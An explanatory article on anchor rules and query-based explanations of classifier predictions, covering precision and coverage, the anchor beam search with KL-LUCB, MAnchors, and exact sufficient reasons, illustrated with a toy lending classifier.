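# Anchor and query-based explanations of classifier predictions, and how they define a feature

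## What an explanation of one prediction claims

Anchor and query-based explanations describe why a classifier assigned a particular input to its class. A classifier is a function, written f, that assigns a class to each input, such as "spam" or "not spam" to an email, or a breed to a photograph of a dog. An anchor is a short if-then rule that, when it holds, keeps the prediction the same with high probability. Query-based methods express the explanation as answers to questions about the input, or as a formal query, like a database query, that picks out the inputs the classifier treats alike. Both belong to explainable AI, a field that exists largely because the most accurate classifiers, especially deep neural networks, are too complicated for anyone to understand by inspecting their parts.

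An explanation of one prediction can reveal that an accurate classifier relies on a quirk of its training data. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier trained to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It classified 94% of unseen posts correctly, but explanations of single predictions showed that the influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. How far a reader can rely on such an explanation depends on exactly what it claims.

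### Instances, features and predicates

The instance, written x, is the input whose prediction someone wants to understand. A feature is any property that an input can have or lack and that an explanation can mention. This definition is deliberately loose and covers a pixel of a certain brightness, a patch of an image, a word, a value in a table column or a named concept such as "has a curved beak". A predicate is a yes-or-no condition on the input. Seldon's *Anchors*, the documentation for a software version of the anchor method, gives "28 < Age < 50" and "Relationship = Husband" as examples. Several predicates joined by "and" make a rule, which selects the part of the population that meets all of them.

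The features in an explanation can differ from the ones the classifier computes with. A text classifier may convert each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that means nothing to a reader, and an image classifier typically works from three colour values per pixel. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore write explanations in an interpretable representation, a separate set of human-readable features. For text, these features record which words are present. For images, they record which superpixels are present. A superpixel is a connected region of similar pixels, grouped together by a segmentation algorithm. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no selection of superpixels can explain the label, because the representation has no feature for the tone of the whole picture.

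Many of these methods treat the classifier as a black box. They generate altered copies of the instance using a rule called the perturbation distribution, run the classifier on each copy and record whether the class changes. Each run on one input is a model call, and these calls often account for most of the computing time. In the 2016 experiments, a laptop took under three seconds to explain a prediction of a random forest (a classifier that pools the votes of many decision trees, here 1,000) using 5,000 altered copies. Explaining one prediction of Inception, a large image network, took around ten minutes.

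### Weights and sufficient conditions

LIME, the method Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in that paper, removes random subsets of the instance's words or superpixels and runs the classifier on each altered copy. It then fits a linear model to the results, counting copies closer to the instance more heavily. Its output is a short list of features, each with a positive or negative weight. If a classifier diagnoses a patient with flu, the list might show sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

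Such a list ranks the features and shows the direction in which each one pushes the prediction, but not how far from the instance the weights still hold. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) gives the example of a classifier that judges whether a review is positive or negative. In a review that contains "not bad", LIME assigns "not" a positive weight. A reader who applies that weight to a review containing "not good" will guess wrong.

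The anchor for the "not bad" review is the rule that if "not" and "bad" both occur, the prediction is "positive", almost whatever the other words are. This is a claim of sufficiency, meaning that given these features, the rest does not matter. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) already put the idea this way in *Nothing Else Matters*, a workshop paper that preceded *Anchors*, with the qualification "with high probability". Their example is a salary classifier that almost always predicts $50,000 or less for a person with no education beyond high school, regardless of age, occupation or anything else in the record.

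A sufficiency claim covers only inputs that have the stated features. The "not bad" rule is therefore no guide to a review without the word "bad", which the classifier may well call positive for other reasons. The rule also may not be the only one, since two quite different sets of features can each be enough for the same prediction. Nor does it describe how the classifier works internally, because two programs that compute in different ways but always return the same classes satisfy exactly the same rules. It omits the sizes and directions that LIME's weights give, but it provides a clear test of when the explanation applies to a new input.

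### Precision and coverage

"Almost always" needs a number. Let φ be any feature of the instance x, whether a single word or a whole rule, and pick an input z at random from some chosen distribution. Then:

precision(φ) = P( z has the same class as x | z has φ )

coverage(φ) = P( z has φ )

Precision is the probability that an input with the feature shares the instance's class, and coverage is the probability that an input has the feature. Seldon gives an example in which an income classifier predicted $50,000 or less for one person. The software returned the anchor "Marital Status = Never-Married AND Relationship = Own-child" with precision 1.00 and coverage 0.13. The rule applied to about 13% of the sampled records, and, to the nearest percent, 100% of the sampled records that met it got the same prediction. *Anchors* sets the minimum precision at 0.95.

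Neither precision nor coverage is very informative alone. A rule that lists every feature of the instance has perfect precision but almost no coverage. The empty rule has no conditions, so it covers every input. If a classifier gives 97% of all inputs the same class, the empty rule has a precision of 0.97 for any of those inputs. That clears the usual threshold without mentioning any feature, and Seldon notes that very imbalanced datasets typically lead to this result. A precision of 0.97 is impressive only if the classifier gives that class to far fewer than 97% of all inputs.

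The "class" in the formula for precision can also mean either the classifier's output or the true label. *Anchors* uses the classifier's output, so precision measures how faithfully the rule describes the classifier, mistakes included, and even a poor classifier can have perfectly precise anchors. Wäldchen, Zimmer and colleagues (2022), in *Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, use the true label, so their precision measures how well the feature indicates the class in the data. For example, a classifier might answer "boat" for every picture with water in it. The feature "water" then has a precision of 1 with respect to the classifier's output, but a much lower one with respect to the true label if the collection includes many pictures of empty sea.

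The distribution is also a choice. It may consist of real data or altered copies of the instance, and the same rule can score well on one and badly on the other.

### Entropy and mutual information

Methods that work through questions need a measure of how much an answer reveals, and they take it from information theory. The entropy of a class Y is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

where the sum runs over the possible classes. It measures uncertainty in bits. Two equally likely classes give 1 bit, and a class that is already certain gives 0. The mutual information between the class and an answer is the average drop in entropy when one learns the answer.

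A set of eight photographs shows four goldfinches and four crows, so the entropy of the class label before any question is 1 bit. The first question is whether the belly is yellow. The answer is "yes" for the two goldfinches in bright plumage and "no" for the two in dull winter plumage and for all four crows.

- After a "yes", which happens in 2 cases out of 8, the bird must be a goldfinch and the entropy is 0.
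- After a "no", in 6 cases out of 8, the odds are two to one for a crow and the entropy is 0.918 bits.

The average remaining entropy is (2/8 × 0) + (6/8 × 0.918) = 0.689 bits, so the mutual information is 1 − 0.689 = 0.311 bits. This is modest, even though the answer to the question sometimes removes all uncertainty, because the average includes the cases where uncertainty remains.

Wäldchen and colleagues use the term a little differently. They compare the entropy of the class before anything is known with its entropy among data points that contain the feature. On that measure, a yellow belly provides the full 1 bit. Their measure is close to precision because both are calculated only from inputs with the feature. With two classes, a precision of 0.95 leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty about the class, and a precision of 1 leaves none.

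### Three meanings of "query"

The word "query" has at least three easily confused meanings in this literature. People who write about black-box methods often use it to mean running the classifier. For example, Seldon describes the anchor algorithm as querying the model in batches of 100 by default. The rest of this report uses "model call" for that operation.

In *Interpretable by Design* (Chattopadhyay, Slocum and colleagues, 2022), a query is a question about the input, such as whether the bird in a photograph has a yellow belly. Formally, it is a function q(x) whose value is the answer. Answers can contain more than a yes or no. In the paper's experiments on small images, including handwritten digits, each query specified the location of a three-by-three-pixel patch, and the answer was the patch's nine pixel values. The user chooses a fixed collection of available queries, called the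 query set, in advance. In what follows, "query" without an adjective has this meaning.

In *Searching for explanations of black-box classifiers in the space of semantic queries*, Liartis, Dervakos and colleagues (2024) use "query" to mean a database query over a knowledge graph, which stores facts about items and the relations between them. Such a query, called a semantic query, returns the items that fit a description, for example all patients with a sore throat and a lung finding. The query searches human-written descriptions of the data, which the classifier may never have received as input.

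Database researchers have recently extended the idea to questions about the classifier. *ExplAIner* (2026) defines a formal language in which users can specify the kind of explanation they want, such as a minimal set of feature values that determines a prediction, and the system computes it.

### Four approaches and a toy classifier

An anchor is a rule under which the prediction stays the same with at least a chosen probability. An exact reason is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take; the literature also calls it a prime implicant, a sufficient reason or an abductive explanation. Information pursuit, the method of Chattopadhyay and colleagues, makes the queries part of the classifier. At each step, the classifier selects the query with the highest expected information about the class given the answers so far, and it then predicts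 from the answers. Semantic queries describe all the items in a collection that receive a certain class, so they explain the classifier's general behaviour more than any one prediction.

These approaches use different kinds of features in their explanations. Wäldchen and colleagues define a feature broadly enough to cover all of them, as the set of data points that contain it.

Such claims can be compared by hand for a classifier with three yes-or-no features, a, b and c. Each feature is true half the time, independently of the others, so the eight possible inputs are equally likely. The classifier returns f = 1 when (a and b) or c holds, and f = 0 otherwise. It could represent a lender who approves applicants with a steady income (a) and low debts (b), and also anyone with a guarantor (c). The prediction to explain is f = 1 for the instance a = 1, b = 1, c = 0, an applicant with a steady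 income and low debts but no guarantor.

| a | b | c | f | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | the instance |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |

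## Anchors: short rules that are enough for the prediction

The "not bad" review showed that a reader of a linear explanation cannot tell where its weights stop holding. Ribeiro and colleagues designed anchors to fix this. A reader might apply the weights only to reviews that resemble the original, but the explanation includes no measure of resemblance and no cut-off. Even with both, the reader would have to add up several weights before guessing each prediction.

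With an anchor, the reader only has to check whether the conditions hold, and makes no guess if one of them fails. The rule can be short and broad where the classifier predicts the same class for many different inputs, but has to be longer and narrower where the class changes easily. A linear explanation has the same form in both cases and doesn't show when its fit is poor.

Rules can also express combinations that a separate weight for each word cannot. One example is a part-of-speech tagger, a program that labels each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. For "play" in "I went to a play yesterday", the anchor was that the previous word is a determiner, such as "a" or "the". When this holds, the tagger almost always labels the word a noun. In "I want to play ball", the previous word is the particle "to", and that alone was enough for the tagger to label "play" a verb.

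### The formal problem

Let A be a rule that is true of the instance x, and let D be the perturbation distribution. Precision and coverage are both measured here on altered copies of x drawn from D. The rule A is an anchor if its precision is at least a threshold τ (tau).

Nobody can calculate this precision exactly for an arbitrary black box. The search can only estimate it from a limited number of model calls, so the definition allows for bad luck in the sampling:

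P( precision(A) ≥ τ ) ≥ 1 − δ

Many rules may pass this test, and Ribeiro and colleagues prefer the one with the greatest coverage. In their 2016 workshop paper, they instead looked for the shortest rule with high precision, reasoning that short rules take less effort to read and usually cover more.

The toy lender approves an applicant when (a and b) or c holds. Eight rules are true of the approved applicant with a steady income (a = 1), low debts (b = 1) and no guarantor (c = 0).

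| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| no conditions | 0.625 | 1 |
| a = 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| b = 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| c = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| a = 1 and b = 1 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| a = 1 and c = 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| b = 1 and c = 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0 | 1.0 | 0.125 |

At τ = 0.95, two rules qualify, and "a = 1 and b = 1" is the better one because it covers twice as many applicants as the rule that lists every feature. Adding a condition never increases coverage, but it can raise or lower precision. For example, adding "c = 0" to "a = 1" lowers precision from 0.75 to 0.5, because lacking a guarantor counts against an applicant.

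Three yes-or-no features give only 2³ = 8 rules. A review with 60 different words gives 2⁶⁰, or about a billion billion, and testing each one would take its own batch of model calls. The method can therefore test only a tiny fraction of them.

### The search, step by step

The search builds rules from the bottom up. It begins with the empty rule and proceeds in rounds.

1. It extends every rule kept from the last round by one more condition that is true of the instance. These longer rules are the candidates.
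2. It discards any candidate whose coverage is no greater than that of the best anchor found so far. Further conditions could never win the coverage back.
3. It estimates the precision of the remaining candidates and keeps the B most precise. Computer scientists call this a beam search, and B is the width of the beam.
4. It draws more copies for each kept rule where necessary, until it is confident that the precision is above τ or confident that it is below.
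5. If a rule passes and covers more than the best anchor so far, it becomes the new best anchor. The search ends when no candidates remain.

On the toy classifier with a beam of two, the first round keeps "a = 1" and "b = 1", neither of which reaches a precision of 0.95, and drops "c = 0". The second round finds "a = 1 and b = 1", with precision 1 and coverage 0.25. Only the full three-condition rule is left for the third round. Since its coverage is only 0.125, the search discards it without calling the model and stops.

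Step 3 uses most of the model calls. If every candidate got the same number of copies, most would go to plainly poor rules, so Ribeiro and colleagues treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts and wants to find the best one in as few pulls as possible. Each candidate rule is a machine, and its precision is the payout. Each pull draws one altered copy that meets the rule, runs the classifier on it, and records whether the class stayed the same.

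The bandit algorithm is KL-LUCB, which Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan published in 2013. It keeps a lower and an upper confidence bound on the precision of every candidate. With a beam of one, the simplest case, it compares the leader, which has the highest average precision so far, with the rival that has the highest upper bound. It draws one more copy for each and updates their bounds. It stops when the rival's upper bound exceeds the leader's lower bound by no more than a tolerance ε. A rule that has already failed several times has a low upper bound, so the algorithm stops using model calls on it early.

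The bounds rest on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Suppose that n copies have met a rule and that a fraction p of them kept the class. A value q remains plausible as the rule's true precision as long as

n × [ p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ] ≤ β,

where β is larger for smaller δ. The smallest and largest plausible values of q are the two bounds. If every copy kept the class, then p = 1 and the lower bound is e^(−β/n). For one rule, checked once with δ = 0.05, β is ln 20, or about 3, and the lower bound passes 0.95 after 59 copies in a row with the same class. The real search needs more than that, because it compares many rules and checks their running totals again and again, which calls for a larger β.

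The 2016 version used Hoeffding bounds, whose width depends on the number of copies but not on p. At the same confidence, a Hoeffding bound needs about 600 copies to come within 0.05 of the observed fraction. The newer bounds reduce the number of copies needed most when precision is close to 1, the range that matters for anchors.

Ribeiro and colleagues set τ = 0.95, B = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 and did not study how sensitive the results are to these choices. Each explanation took a few seconds to a few minutes.

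### What the guarantee promises

The numbers τ and δ are easy to confuse. With τ = 0.95, a rule still counts as an anchor if up to one in twenty of the copies that meet it receive a different class. If δ = 0.05, there is up to a 5% chance that the sample was misleading and the rule's true precision is below 0.95. More model calls make a misleading sample less likely, but they don't reduce the share of exceptions that τ allows.

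In each round, KL-LUCB guarantees with probability 1 − δ that the least precise rule it keeps is at most ε less precise than the least precise of the true best B. This guarantee doesn't extend across rounds, and there is no comparable guarantee for coverage. If two conditions matter only in combination, each may look useless alone, and the beam may drop both before the search tries them together. A wider beam makes this less likely but requires more model calls.

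Precision also depends on the distribution D. Suppose 95% of the lender's applicants have a guarantor, while income and debts are each still favourable half the time. The classifier now approves 0.95 + (0.05 × 0.25) = 96.25% of all applicants, so the empty rule is an anchor with the greatest possible coverage. An approved applicant without a guarantor would receive an explanation with no conditions, even though the approval depended entirely on steady income and low debts.

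*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that an anchor with precision exactly 1 is informative about the classifier, however complicated the classifier is. An anchor may not be informative if τ allows a few exceptions, because the exceptions of an arbitrarily complicated classifier can lie anywhere among the inputs that meet the rule, including the ones the reader cares about. The rule becomes informative again if the reader knows that the classifier belongs to a restricted family. A precision of 0.95 is therefore safest to rely on when there is some outside reason to think that the exceptions do not cluster around the case being explained.

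### Features and alterations by type of data

The search needs only a list of conditions that are true of the instance and a way to generate copies that meet a chosen few of them. It doesn't depend on what the conditions describe, so the same algorithm works on very different inputs, and whoever sets it up decides what a feature is. The 2018 paper makes the following choices.

| Data | Feature in the rule | What happens to the rest | Example |
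|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | A category, or an interval of a numerical column | The other columns take their values together from a row of a real dataset | Credit score of 649 or less: bad loan |
| Text | The presence of a word | Random words of the same type and similar meaning replace some of the others | "not" and "bad": positive |
| Images | A superpixel | A different picture covers the other superpixels | Several parts of a dog: beagle |
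| Visual question answering | The presence of a word in the question | The picture stays fixed and other words in the question change | "What": dog |

In visual question answering, a program answers a written question about a picture. The one-word anchor "What" exposed a fault in one such system. For a photograph of a dog, the system answered "dog" to most questions containing "What", including one about the floor. The workshop paper had already reported similar faults in another system, which answered "banana" to about 95% of the questions containing "What" and "2" to about 95% of those containing "many". Ribeiro and colleagues produced the altered questions with a bigram language model, which picks each word according to the word before it.

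Anchors for tables can also expose unfairness. For a classifier that predicted whether released prisoners would be rearrested, one anchor had five conditions, including that the person was male and black. Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that the model would be unfair if a court used it for bail decisions.

Software packages differ in how they alter the inputs. Seldon's version can replace a word with an "unknown" marker, a similar word, or a word to which a language model assigns a high probability at that point. For images, it can fill each superpixel outside the rule with its average colour or cover it with part of another picture. Two people who run anchors on the same review or photograph can get different rules if they alter it differently, because the method measures precision on the altered copies.

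The condition "age = 34" would cover hardly anyone, so the software divides numerical columns into intervals and writes rules such as "28 < age ≤ 37". Seldon's version places the cuts at percentiles of the training data. Its example uses the 25th, 50th and 75th, which gives four intervals with about equal numbers of people.

This assumes that the classifier treats everyone in an interval much alike. If a lender's classifier approves all applicants over 40 and no one else, and the cuts are at ages 35 and 45, the narrowest condition available for a 42-year-old is "35 < age ≤ 45". If ages are spread evenly, half of the people in that interval are too young for approval, so the precision is 0.5, and no condition on another column can raise it. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that their search can always fall back on a rule that matches the instance exactly, but a rule made of intervals cannot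 match it exactly. According to Seldon's documentation, the cuts can make the precision threshold unreachable, in which case the software returns a rule that falls short of it.

One remedy is to choose the cuts based on the classes. *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2022) mentions a modified version of anchors by Delaunay and colleagues (2020) that learns the smallest number of intervals needed to separate the classes. It also mentions a related method by Amoukou and Brunel (2022) that handles numerical columns without dividing them into intervals in advance.

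An example from astronomy illustrates interval rules in practice. In *Interpretable machine learning for finding intermediate-mass black holes*, Pasquato, Trevisan and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier made of 1,000 small decision trees on simulated star clusters. From six measurements, it predicts whether a cluster contains a black hole of at least 100 solar masses. They then applied it to 161 real clusters in the Milky Way and computed anchors for the promising ones.

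For the cluster NGC 5986, the anchor had three conditions: a luminosity above about 140,000 Suns, half of the light within 3.15 parsecs, and a core radius above 1.05 parsecs. Its precision was 1.000 and its coverage was 0.006, or about one cluster out of 161, so the anchor may describe only NGC 5986. The anchor for NGC 2298 used all six measurements. A few anchors fell below the usual precision threshold of 0.95, the lowest at 0.870. Pasquato and colleagues found that many of the anchors made physical sense, but that the number of conditions and the variety of cut-offs made them hard to interpret. They also trained a second classifier that consists only of a short list of rules, which was easier to understand but performed somewhat worse.

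### What anchors return for text

Lopardo and colleagues tested anchors on simple classifiers, where the important words are known in advance, because nobody knows the right explanation for a complicated one. Their analysis covers two-class classifiers that count the words in a document and ignore their order. It follows the default behaviour of the code that accompanies the 2018 paper, as of February 2023.

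They report that this default differs from the paper in two ways. The code replaces each word outside the candidate rule with the "unknown" marker with probability 1/2, whereas the paper describes replacing words with similar ones. The code also minimises the rule's length instead of maximising its coverage. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) explain in a shorter article, *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers*, that coverage can take a lot of computation and that the documents it requires may not be available. Length is only a rough substitute for coverage, because a single rare word can cover fewer documents than two common words together.

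To simplify the mathematics, Lopardo and colleagues study an idealised search that examines every possible rule. It keeps those with a precision of at least 0.95, selects the shortest, and breaks ties by precision. They show that the selected rule never includes a word the classifier ignores. The actual software sometimes includes such words because it estimates precision from a limited sample.

Their most striking result concerns a classifier that calls a review positive if it contains both "very" and "good". For "Food is very good!", the anchor correctly consists of those two words. If "very" occurs several times and the rule contains only "good", the classifier changes its answer only when the alteration removes every "very". With four occurrences, this happens with probability (1/2)⁴ = 1/16, so the rule's precision is 0.9375, which is below the required threshold. With five, the probability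 is 1/32 and the precision is 0.969, which is above it. The search then returns "good" alone because it is the shorter rule. One more "very" in the review therefore removes the word from the explanation, even though the classifier still requires it. In 100 runs on each review, the software behaved as predicted, with some random variation.

The next case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each word's count by a coefficient λ and by a factor v that is larger for rarer words, then adds up the results. It labels the review positive if the total plus a constant is above zero. Under some further assumptions, Lopardo and colleagues show that the anchor takes words in order of λ × v, starting with the highest, and stops as soon as the precision is high enough. Words that count against the prediction never appear. For such a classifier, an anchor is therefore the top of a list of words ranked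 by weight, and it also shows how many of them are enough for the prediction.

To check this on real reviews, they trained linear classifiers on three datasets and measured the overlap between each anchor and the same number of top-ranked words. Overlap is the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the two sets combined, so 1 is a perfect match.

| Reviews | All positive predictions | Predictions made with less than 75% confidence |
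|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Yelp | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| IMDB (films) | 0.32 | 0.59 |

Anchors match the words with the largest coefficients well for uncertain predictions but poorly for confident ones. When the classifier is very confident, many different small sets of words are enough to keep the class, and the software picks one more or less at random. The words it leaves out may therefore have larger coefficients than the words in the anchor.

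The results for neural networks were similar. Lopardo and colleagues replaced λ with the partial derivative of the network's output with respect to the word, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in that input. For networks with 3, 10 and 20 layers, the average overlap ranged from 0.45 to 0.76 on all positive predictions and from 0.68 to 0.83 on the least confident ones. These results are experimental, without a proof, and all the networks took word counts as input, so they provide little evidence about language models that read words in order.

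### Reusing earlier rules

The number of model calls is a serious obstacle when each call is slow. In *MAnchors*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) measured an average of 513 seconds to find one anchor when the classifier was the 8-billion-parameter language model Llama 3. The standard search starts from the empty rule every time, even if it has just explained a very similar input. MAnchors stores earlier inputs, each with an unfinished rule from its search, and reuses them.

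The stored rules have a precision of about 0.8, well below the final threshold. At that stage a rule is still short and broad, so it is more likely to suit another input. When a new input arrives, the method looks for the most similar input in memory. If none is similar enough, it runs the ordinary search and stores the intermediate rule. Otherwise it adapts that input's rule in two steps.

The first step, which Yu and colleagues call horizontal transformation, replaces each feature in the old rule with the most similar feature of the new input. In one of their examples, the memory holds the review "This is the best movie that I've ever seen", with the rule "best". The new text, "He was really nice today and helped me a lot", does not contain "best", so the method replaces it with the closest word, "nice". For images, the method swaps superpixels in the same way, for example one cat's ears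 for another's. A quick check then removes conditions of little use. The second step, vertical transformation, uses the normal search to add conditions until the rule's precision reaches the threshold. Because this step tests the rule on copies of the new input, a bad match in memory leads to extra conditions but does not leave the rule's precision below the threshold.

| Task and classifier | Standard search | MAnchors | Speed-up |
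|---|---|---|---|
| Income, random forest | 8.51 s | 4.02 s | 2.11× |
| Income, neural network | 0.23 s | 0.12 s | 1.87× |
| Income, boosted trees | 0.18 s | 0.10 s | 1.76× |
| Film reviews, random forest | 32.10 s | 18.92 s | 1.69× |
| Film reviews, Llama 3 | 513.06 s | 58.70 s | 8.74× |
| Images, YOLOv8 | 61.34 s | 31.91 s | 1.92× |

The gain is largest for Llama 3, where model calls take up nearly all the time and MAnchors avoids 87% of them. With Gemma 2, a smaller language model, the speed-ups were 4.56× and 2.91× on two other text datasets. MAnchors doesn't help someone who wants a single explanation, because its memory starts empty and takes up to about 100 inputs per category to fill.

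The rules also become somewhat worse. For Llama 3, the average length rose 24%, from 4.34 to 5.39 conditions, and coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09. Yu and colleagues had tuned the settings to maximize speed while keeping the average change below 25% in length and 10% in coverage, so this result is at the limit they had set. On one of the Gemma datasets, coverage fell by nearly a quarter, from 0.17 to 0.13. Yu and colleagues also report running both methods with δ = 0.6, which they describe as the default. By their definition of δ, this requires only 40% confidence that the precision reaches 0.95, whereas the 2018 paper used 95%.

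### Overly long rules and conflicting rules

Ribeiro and colleagues describe two main problems that anchors can have. The first arises for predictions close to the decision boundary, where almost any change to the input changes the class. In their example, an income classifier gave a married blue-collar worker with a high-school education a 57% probability of earning more than $50,000. The anchor needed nine of twelve possible conditions: country, capital loss, race, relationship, marital status, age group, sex, education and occupation.

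The rule is correct, and the reader can infer from its length that the prediction was a close call. It is otherwise not very informative, because hardly anyone else meets all nine conditions and the rule doesn't show which matter most. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that LIME's weights may be more useful in such a case, as long as the reader does not apply them too widely. They expect the same problem with very rare classes.

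The second problem is that two anchors with opposite predictions can apply to the same input. Ribeiro and colleagues considered this unlikely, and a simple calculation supports this for any one pair of rules. Every input in the overlap is an exception to at least one of the rules, because the classifier's prediction can't match both. If each rule covers 10% of inputs and has a precision of 0.95, its exceptions make up 0.5% of inputs, so the overlap cannot exceed 1%.

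However, a large collection of anchors contains many pairs that could conflict. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) reports a rerun of the 2018 experiments on income, rearrest and loans, using four types of classifier and generating an anchor for every instance in the validation data. Overlapping anchors with opposite predictions appeared for every dataset and every classifier. The conflicts also suggested that the quality of anchors depends on how well the classifier predicts.

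Showing people fewer rules makes conflicts between rules rarer. To summarise a classifier, Ribeiro and colleagues choose a few anchors, one at a time, that together cover as many instances as possible. This favours rules that overlap little. In the workshop paper, the best two anchors covered 65% of the inputs for an income classifier and 81% for one that predicted whether patients would return to hospital.

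They also suggest raising the precision threshold, which leaves less room for exceptions and therefore for overlap. *ReasonX* (2026) reports that a higher threshold made anchors both longer and narrower, on average, over 100 test instances. A user who wants fewer conflicts therefore has to accept more rules like the one with nine conditions.

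## Exact reasons: rules that hold for every input

Anchors can conflict only because they allow exceptions. Several researchers who work with formal logic argue that explanations should allow none. In their view, if even one input has the stated features but gets a different class, those features were not a sufficient reason for the prediction.

Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, define such a reason as a minimal set of feature values that makes all the other features irrelevant. Let S be a set of features, and let x_S be the values that the instance x has for them. S is an exact reason for the prediction f(x) if:

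- f(z) = f(x) for every possible input z that has the values x_S, and
- no smaller set contained in S has this property.

The toy lender approved an applicant with a steady income (a = 1), low debts (b = 1) and no guarantor (c = 0). Fixing a = 1 and b = 1 leaves two possible applicants, one with a guarantor and one without, and the lender approves both. Fixing only a = 1 leaves four, and the lender rejects the one with high debts and no guarantor, so {a} is not sufficient. The set {b} is not sufficient either, which makes {a, b} an exact reason.

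A minimal set is not always the smallest one. If the applicant also had a guarantor, both {a, b} and {c} would be exact reasons. Neither contains the other, but {c} is smaller.

Shih and colleagues give a larger example, a university admissions classifier with four yes-or-no features: work experience, a first-time application, a passed entrance exam and good grades. An applicant with all four has three exact reasons for admission. One is work experience together with good grades. The other two combine a first-time application and a passed exam with either work experience or good grades. For a rejected first-time applicant with work experience, the only exact reason is the failed exam together with the poor grades. Shih and colleagues describe an anchor as a probabilistic extension of this idea.

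### Finding a reason by dropping features

The usual search for an exact reason starts with every feature of the instance and removes features one at a time, whereas the anchor search starts from an empty rule and adds conditions. For each feature, the exact search checks for a counterexample, which is an input that matches the instance on all the other remaining features but gets a different class. If a counterexample exists, the search keeps the feature. Otherwise, it removes it permanently.

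For the toy applicant, the search runs as follows:

1. Try to drop a. With b = 1 and c = 0 fixed, the input (0, 1, 0) is a counterexample, so a stays.
2. Try to drop b. The input (1, 0, 0) is a counterexample, so b stays.
3. Try to drop c. With a = 1 and b = 1 fixed, there is no counterexample, so c goes.

One pass is enough, because removing more features later only allows more inputs and cannot make an earlier counterexample disappear.

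With three features, a person can look for counterexamples by hand. For larger classifiers, *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) translates the classifier into a set of logical or arithmetic constraints and gives them to a solver. The solver either finds a counterexample or proves that none exists, usually without checking the inputs one by one. Unlike the anchor search, this method requires access to the classifier's internals. Shih and colleagues first translate the whole classifier into a decision diagram, a compact kind of flowchart. The diagram makes later questions easy to answer, but its size can grow exponentially with the number of features.

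*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) works through an animal classifier made of seven decision trees, one for each class. Each tree checks a single feature and returns a score, and the class with the highest score wins. A bear produces milk, which gives "mammal" a score of 0.3615. No other class can score more than 0.2853, which "bird" gets from feathers, so the solver can drop every feature except milk, including the absence of feathers. When it tries to drop milk, it finds a counterexample, an animal with feathers and no milk, which the classifier calls a bird. The exact reason for the prediction is therefore that the bear produces milk.

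The order in which the search tries features can change the reason it finds. In the 2018 experiments, Ignatiev and colleagues trained small networks to tell two handwritten digits apart and treated each of the 784 pixels as a feature. When the search went from the top left corner to the bottom right, it removed the top of the image and kept the bottom. The result was logically correct but gave a person little idea of why the image looked like a 1 or a 3. Starting with pixels far from the centre, or with dark pixels, gave different reasons for the same prediction.

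These reasons were also very long, averaging 64% of the pixels, or about 500. Each took about 53 seconds to find, although the networks had only one hidden layer of 15 or 20 neurons. On tables with 9 to 32 columns, the average reason still used 60.5% of the columns. Searching for the smallest reason reduced this to 52.6% on the datasets where the search finished in time, but it was much slower and failed on three datasets.

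The length of a reason depends on the classifier as well as on the data. Shih and colleagues explained why a simple probabilistic classifier used 16 votes to label a member of the US Congress a Republican, and the shortest reasons had nine votes. For the same record, four neural networks trained by Ignatiev and colleagues had reasons with three to five votes. Ignatiev and colleagues suggest that the networks may generalise better, but short reasons are weak evidence of that, because a classifier that used only one irrelevant vote would have reasons one vote long.

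### Features as input variables with known values

An exact reason needs a fixed list of input variables, each with a known set of possible values. "Every possible input" then usually means every combination of those values. The claim is therefore precise, but it also covers combinations that never occur, such as a husband who has never married.

Reasons can be longer than necessary when they must also hold for combinations of features that cannot occur. Suppose every applicant with a steady income also has low debts. Then the counterexample to {a}, an applicant with a steady income and high debts, cannot exist, so {a} becomes an exact reason. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) generalises the definition of Shih and colleagues by requiring a reason to hold only for inputs that satisfy the constraints. Someone has to supply those constraints,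 which is feasible for a table of personal data but much harder for photographs.

The basic definition also fixes each feature at exactly one value. A reason that includes "age = 42" applies to very few people, even if the classifier treats everyone over 40 alike. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) replaces each value v_j with a set E_j that contains it. For a category, E_j is a list of permitted values, and for a number it is an interval. The rule

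if x_j is in E_j for every feature j in S, then f(x) = f(instance)

must hold for every possible input, and no E_j can grow any further without breaking it. The method first finds an ordinary exact reason and then widens one feature at a time. One example in the paper widens a single value to the interval from 3.4 to 6.6.

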